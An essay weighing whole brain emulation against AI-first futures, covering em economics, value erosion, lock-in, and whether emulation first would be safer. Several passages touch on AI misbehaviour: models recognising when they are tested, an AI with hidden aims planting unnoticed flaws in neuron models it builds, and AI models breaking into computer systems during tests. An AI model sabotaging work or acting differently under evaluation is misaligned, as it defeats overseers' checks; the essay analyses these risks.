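Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists the usual reasons for expecting human-like minds to lose: other software might have fewer biases, more reliable memory and better communication, and might be easier for people to understand and modify. But language, firms, law and government already suit human-like software. When Hanson polled his Twitter followers in August 2017, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software. Most of those who expected it to lose thought entirely new kinds would beat it. Hanson found this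 odd, because a new kind would start with less investment, and none of the usual reasons explained why it should beat the familiar kinds.

Hanson's followers vaguely expected a new kind of software, and their expectation has held up better than his objection to it. Large language models are close to what they had in mind, and investment soon followed. These models also learn from human writing, so they suit human language and office work much better than older programs did, which was supposed to be the ems' advantage. Hanson also argued that brains are highly integrated, whereas programmers build software from separate modules that are quick to write but soon become hard to maintain. A trained network is much less modular than the programs he described.

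Sharing hardware with AI would also deprive ems of a protection that humans have. In Restrepo's model, a person keeps a small wage after machines can do everything, because a human brain can't be put to any other use. The chips that run an em could run AI instead. An em would get a job only if it produced more per unit of computing than AI did, so an em that was even slightly worse than AI at everything would have no work.

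At present prices, even the simplest human brain model would cost at least 200 times as much to run as a full-time AI worker. Cheaper chips would lower both costs. If better algorithms kept making AI three times cheaper every year and emulation gained nothing similar, the gap would be nearly 50,000-fold after five years. Simpler models of brain cells could narrow it, and AI's gains may slow, but to find work, ems would probably need tasks that AI still did badly or customers who wanted a human mind.

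Owners might also try to close the gap by removing mental traits that a job didn't require. A reader of *Can Human-Like Software Win?* imagined a helpline em that didn't mind insults, and a programmer em with no sex drive or wish for glory. If computing power were scarce, cutting any mental circuit would save money. Another reader doubted that owners would cut speech or higher thought, since workers in firms and teams need both. A third, commenting on Hanson's other post, pointed out that cash machines, unlike bank clerks, have no social relationships.

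Hanson's scenario allows only limited tweaks to an em's mind. If that is right, most of this cutting would be impossible, and ems would find it harder to catch up because AI's developers could keep redesigning their product while an em's owner couldn't. If deeper changes were possible, ems might keep some jobs by becoming much less like the people they came from. Hanson's claim that ems could win back some work is plausible for a few tasks, but it is much less plausible that they would earn even the 10% of world income he has in mind.

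An AI-first order would probably not give way to an age of em. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson predicts that an economy dominated by AI, whether ems or something more alien, would face another great transition within a year or two. In an AI-first order, that transition might be hard to notice as a separate event, because each generation of AI would already differ from the one before.

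### Erosion, lock-in and the pace of change

Whichever machine workers came first, competition could gradually remove things that people value. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but leads to a dystopia. In Shulman's summary of the danger, competition among ems could largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience.

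Alexander illustrates this with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms, and each change raises profits. Banks run by algorithms replace the human shareholders. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and no human is involved at any point. Such an economy could grow forever without benefiting anyone. He calls it the Ascended Economy, a phrase he uses when describing the writer Nick Land's ideas, and thinks ems would be an early stage of it. Employers could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant with no bodily side effects, or control its feelings of reward directly, until it never wanted to think about anything except its task.

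In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson answers that human traits mostly exist because they are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form lasting relationships. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, is the kind of person an em economy would copy unchanged. In Hanson's summary of the book, ems are unlikely to lose any major human ability, though they might lose some interest in art, sex or parenting.

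This is a good reason to doubt that the most productive ems would be mindless in the first months, but we can't infer from it what a thousand years of experiments would produce. One reader of Hanson's reply noted that an em who did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry with its copies, and that whoever designed it could collect a licence fee of, say, 5% of their wages. With rewards like that, many people would look for such changes. Hanson offers no assurances about the long term.

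Only ems are in danger of losing human traits, because other AI doesn't start with a human mind. In the AI-first scenario, the workers might have no happiness to lose, and the concern would be whether people still decided what the economy was for. Alexander's battery company could arise in either scenario, but it might arise sooner with AI because employers wouldn't need centuries of subjective time to wear human minds down into suitable workers.

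Competition could also end with one group in permanent control. Shulman describes how a government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal em. It could keep the force loyal indefinitely by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. The government could then assign a watcher to every resident and use this power to protect a liberal constitution, or to maintain a dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow.

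In a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman applied his argument about superorganisms to AI as well. AI may be even better suited to forming them than ems are, because every copy of a trained model starts from the same file, and its operator can end a session and start a new one without first finding a person who accepts deletion. But nobody can yet be sure what a model's motives are, so a ruler who relied on AI police might fix in place a goal that even the ruler didn't want. An em police force would at least have the loyalties of a known person, whom the ruler could have watched for years.

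Change would be too fast for human institutions in both scenarios, but ems would suffer less from it because they could write their own laws at their own speed. Some human minds would therefore still be following events. In an AI-first economy that grew as fast, no human mind could keep up, and people would have to rely on other AI to tell them what was happening. They would have more time to prepare if AI took over gradually, as it has so far.

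Shulman thinks superorganisms might also stop competition from eroding what people value. Rival states could form joint inspection teams with copies from each side, seal them inside a program that every side can examine, and let them send out only short public messages. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home. Enough agreements of this kind could together create a world government able to limit risky experiments on minds and stop space colonists from spending nearly everything they find on expanding faster. But a government with enough power to prevent all such competition could make its own mistakes permanent.

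## Would it be safer to have emulation first?

Faithful emulations of trustworthy people would probably help humanity manage powerful AI if they arrived before it. But as of 2026, they could arrive first only if governments held AI back for decades. A less demanding plan is to pause AI development later, for a year or more, and have the AI that exists by then build the emulations. Emulation research that stops halfway could help others build dangerous AI.

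### The case for emulation first

The idea that emulation would be safer was once popular among people who worried about AI. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to enter the age of human-level AI.

The main attraction of having emulation first is that an em would start with the values of a known person. Because ems would be psychologically human, people could, before the technology existed, choose whom to scan and design institutions for ems. In her talk on emulation as a platform for safe AI, Salamon adds that operators could test an em, restart it from the same saved state and test it again. They could then give it a narrow role in an organisation whose behaviour was more predictable than any one member's.

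Ems could also provide more time to work on safety. The United States had the nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leading emulation project had a similar lead and its ems ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years before anyone caught up. They would also find AI easier to supervise, because they would have 1,000 subjective days to watch a one-day AI experiment.

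Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, suggests that ems might also make it easier for governments to ban the more dangerous kinds of AI, by doing the work that people would otherwise want AI for.

The first ems would probably be too slow and expensive for much of this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical analysis from 2026, estimates how fast a detailed human brain model could run on about 20,000 of today's AI chips. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11. The analysis puts the practical limit at roughly five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 subjective years instead of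 4,000.

At $2 per chip-hour, such an em would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 per hour of thought at the top speed. A thousand researcher-years of 2,000 hours each would then cost $16 billion, compared with $400 million for human experts at $200 an hour. Ems could become much cheaper, but someone would have to bring the cost down while rivals were still working on AI.

### Are copied humans safe?

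Human values include ambition, cruelty and loyalty to one's own side, and few people have ever held the kind of power a fast, copyable mind would have. Copying also removes the safeguard of having different people who can check one another. Suppose 1% of candidates would abuse their position. Among 1,000 different people, about ten would do so, and the rest could try to stop them. With 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that none would and a 1% chance that all would. Shulman's superorganisms would make this worse, since their members would be ready to die for a shared aim.

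The first volunteers would probably also tolerate risk better than most people, because they would have to accept a scan that killed them. That is a drawback in someone whose job is to be careful with AI.

An inaccurate em might not have the values of its original. According to the 2026 analysis, antidepressants change how people process emotions, and a small variation in a single gene measurably affects how people think. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days seem especially sensitive to brain chemistry like this. If an emulation got those rules slightly wrong, it might talk like the original at first and then drift, as a person might after years on a drug. The analysis describes it as quite possible that the result would be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

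Repeated tests would catch some of these faults, but others develop slowly. Testers would need ten years to learn how an em behaved after 50 subjective years if it ran at five times human speed, or 18 days if it ran at 1,000 times human speed.

Some plans go further and have ems make themselves much more intelligent so they can restrain dangerous AI. Nobody knows how to make a brain much more intelligent. The obvious method is to try many small changes on copies and keep the copies that score best, but an intelligence test wouldn't detect that a copy had become less kind. If a common drug can alter someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could alter it far more.

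The analysis also questions whether ems would be more trustworthy than AI, since researchers can inspect a language model's internal activity and put far more effort into training and testing it. That seems too favourable to AI, because recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* accepts that a true human emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" AI, meaning AI that wants roughly what people want. An accurate copy of a person with a long record of decency is probably a better starting point than a mind whose motives nobody can read, but early ems may not be accurate copies.

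### Two transitions instead of one

Ems would not remove the need to deal with AI. If ems could build it, as they probably could before long, humanity would go through one dangerous transition when ems arrived and another when AI did. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, e the risk from the arrival of ems, and q the remaining risk from AI once ems exist. Emulation first is safer only if

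e + (1 − e)·q < p

which means that q must be below

(p − e) / (1 − e)

If the arrival of ems carries a 10% risk, creating them first is safer only if they reduce the risk from AI enough to compensate. An AI risk of 50% would have to fall to 44%, a cut of about a ninth, while a risk of 15% would have to fall to under 6%, a cut of nearly two thirds. If AI's risk is 10% or less, creating ems first can't be safer, even if they eliminate that risk.

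Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the arrival of AI would probably be less dangerous if emulations came first, but that the combined risk of both arrivals might still be higher than if AI came first. He thought the emulation-first route was attractive only if one was quite pessimistic about how biological humans would handle AI by themselves.

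How much ems would reduce the risk from AI depends on how they used their speed. If they accelerated safety research and the development of more powerful AI by the same factor, each new generation of AI would get no more safety work than before. To reduce the risk, they would have to put a larger share of their effort into safety or agree to hold back AI development. Salamon thinks ems could make such agreements easier because people could plan in advance for beings much like themselves, whereas developers in an arms race tend to sacrifice safety for speed. She judged that emulation probably improves humanity's chances, but was least certain about whether anyone could make it come first.

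### Could partial success make AI more dangerous?

The technologies that emulation needs could also help people build brain-like AI, which would use the brain's methods without copying any particular person's brain. Bostrom thinks it fairly likely that AI based on partial emulations would arrive before full emulation, even if emulation research went quickly (*Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*).

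The essay against emulation research bases its case on this point. Researchers will understand some cell types, brain areas and forms of learning years before others, and AI developers are well placed to exploit whatever becomes available. Even a partial emulation as limited as an accurate long-term model of one neuron could contain something that makes human brains powerful, but it would lack much of what makes people humane. The essay therefore argues that solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad, and is much more likely.

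Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would add to the danger. Researchers who can't measure how a set of neurons learns could train an artificial network to do the same job. A network that does the job is much easier to find than one that does it the way the human neurons do, so each replacement could make the system more capable and less like a person.

The essay considers several ways to avoid helping AI developers and finds them all weak. A secret project would have to prevent leaks from a very large, long scientific effort. Researchers could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but in practice they would need partial models to test their methods. They could leave out the slow processes behind learning, but the emulation might then behave like a person for only about 30 seconds, and would be about as useful as a language model.

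The essay's author has the impression that neuroscience has so far contributed few ideas to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists understand. But there is demand for such ideas. A company called Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists describes collecting data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

The 2026 analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The estimate is a rough calculation from an appendix that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, and it averages in the cases where the money achieves nothing. The essay is about what would happen if a project made serious progress, so both could be right. A small project is probably harmless, but only because it probably won't get far, and that is a poor reason to fund it.

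One participant in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, however, guessed that emulation offered more opportunities for research that wouldn't contribute much to brain-like AI, though they didn't know the field well. They had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI.

Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would uncover dangerous methods on the way, but he distinguishes mapping the brain's connections from working out how it learns. In his view, the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms. A wiring map of an adult cortex mostly records what those algorithms have learned, as the weights of a trained neural network do, and gives only indirect evidence of how they learn. Smaller studies have already examined the typical circuits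 in detail, so he expects a map of the whole cortex to add little that AI developers could use.

Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons that produce innate drives, such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. Researchers carefully describe about ten a year, so describing them all would take centuries at that pace. A wiring map would help them find the groups that matter most. Knowing how the brain produces concern for others might help developers give AI something similar, and Byrnes wants researchers to learn this well before anyone understands the cortex.

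The essay describes this as somewhat plausible but expresses doubt that the benefit would be large. An emulation project would also map the cortex and would still need to know how the cortex learns. Byrnes's distinction is therefore a good defence of brain mapping, but not of a plan to build complete emulations before AI.

### Slow computers, early scans and stolen chips

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, ask what would make emulation itself more or less risky. They conclude that it would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because the slower computers of that time would make its effects more gradual.

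Suppose researchers learn how to emulate a brain when an em costs $40 million a year to run. A billion dollars a year would pay for 25 ems, and society could adapt as hardware improved. If the same discovery came 30 years later, and hardware costs had halved every two years, an em would cost about $1,200 a year. The same budget would then pay for more than 800,000 ems at once, or for fewer but much faster ones.

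*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) examines how the safety of having emulation first depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Half of the successful scenarios produced an emulation before 2064. Computing power arrived last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

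If computing power were the last thing needed for human emulation, people would have plenty of warning, because researchers could already emulate small animals. A late breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, when computers could already run huge numbers of ems. Sandberg stresses that the probabilities are mostly his own guesses.

The AI boom has made emulation more likely to arrive suddenly, since computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The 2026 analysis estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for at most 2,000 ems. If the stock doubled every year and an em still needed as many chips, the limit would be about 2 million ems by the end of 2036, so the argument for a gradual arrival weakens as companies build more chips for AI.

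Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when emulation became possible, so the initial population of ems would be larger. Sandberg notes that if scanning came last, a few brains might serve as templates for many ems. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, emulating all of them would produce ten bad actors whom the others could restrain, while copying only a few would create a small chance that every em is bad. Byrnes thinks that brain-like AI and emulation might also arrive close together if complete human wiring maps already existed when researchers learned how the brain computes.

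Computer security may matter more than either of these. If owners can protect their computers, an em that wants more copies of itself has to earn or borrow the money for hardware. If computing power is easy to steal, an em or its operator can run more copies by breaking into other people's machines, and whoever steals fastest can add copies fastest. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if computers are secure, and more likely to destabilise relations between countries if they are not. The incentive to steal grows as each em needs fewer chips. At 20,000 chips per em, a thief who seized 1% of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run only 20 ems.

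Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Openness would probably make emulation safer if computers were secure, presumably because it would stop one group from getting far ahead, but if they were insecure it could give the software to anyone able to steal the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to think that computers could be made secure. That looks less certain after AI models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. Openness would also give AI developers every partial result, so a project that followed this advice could not keep its discoveries from them.

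### How long would AI have to wait?

People still work on emulation as a safety strategy. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists talks on emulation and AI strategy, and on the challenge of making ems economically competitive. The institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) also covered devices that connect brains to computers, the link between brain mapping and AI safety, and "lo-fi" approaches to emulation.

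Lower-fidelity methods could be quicker. For example, researchers might record a person's brain activity and behaviour and train a network to predict both. But like a language model trained on a diary, the network would learn only what the records revealed, so it would be much less likely than a copy of the brain to have the person's values.

The wait for a full emulation depends on when the pause begins. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, so a pause starting now would have to last about two decades, and longer to produce a copy of a particular person. If the pause began only once AI could do most of the research, the 2026 analysis estimates that an emulation would take six months with nearly everything going right, and more realistically over a year.

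If a pause has the same chance of collapsing in each month it lasts, and lasts L years on average, its chance of surviving the T years the project needs is e^(−T/L), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

| Average length of the pause | Chance of finishing a 1-year project | Chance of finishing a 20-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | Practically zero |
| 5 years | 82% | 2% |
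| 20 years | 95% | 37% |
| 100 years | 99% | 82% |

If emulation took 20 years to develop, other AI would have to be paused for longer than anyone could reasonably promise. An ordinary international agreement might last long enough for a one-year project, but it would have to begin just as AI was becoming most valuable to the countries and companies giving it up.

The analysis applies the same reasoning to funding emulation now. It estimates that $100 million would shorten the later project by about 0.3 months, raising the chance of finishing in time by about 0.3 percentage points. It gives a 1% chance that ems are useful and the world agrees to a pause, and assumes that having ems would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction of about three in a million. The 1% and the 10 percentage points are guesses, and a supporter who replaced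 the 1% with 10% would calculate a benefit ten times as large. But the time saved would still be small, because advanced AI could redo most of today's research quickly.

### Having AI build the emulations

Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could build emulations, which would then build more advanced AI. Developers would stop at AI that could do excellent neuroscience but that people could still control. From then on, the emulations would decide what to build next.

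Even superintelligent AI could not emulate a human brain within a few days. It would first need to learn how neurons change over time, and neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. It would then have to test the whole method on at least one mouse, because scanning a human brain destroys it and any information missed would be lost. To scan a human brain in a year, workers or robots would cut it into about 1.2 million cubes of one cubic millimetre, treat each with chemicals for four or five days, and image them with some 16,000 microscopes. More microscopes would speed this up, but the chemistry alone takes several weeks.

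This plan avoids much of the problem of partial results. The essay against emulation research accepts that a race to build an emulation could make sense if another group had already discovered the brain's dangerous methods but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. Similarly, once AI is good enough to do the neuroscience, a partial brain model can add less to it.

Trust is a harder problem, because an AI with hidden aims could put flaws in the neuron models that no human would notice. Sceptics can also ask why people who trust an AI to build a mind wouldn't trust it to do safety research. The best answer is that emulation is easier to check. One reader of the essay argues that ordinary scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, then move on to monkeys, whereas nobody has an equally clear measure of progress in making AI safe. Friends and colleagues could question a human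 em for months about things only the original would know. They would learn a lot about its memory and personality, but less about how it would use power.

According to the analysis, AI will probably outclass ems at almost every kind of mental work by then, so ems would be worth their cost only where a decision required human judgement. The analysis adds that living humans with AI assistants could fill most of those roles for far less money, without anyone having to die for a scan. Ems would have a clear advantage over these humans only if they could run much faster than people, and on present estimates the first ems could not.
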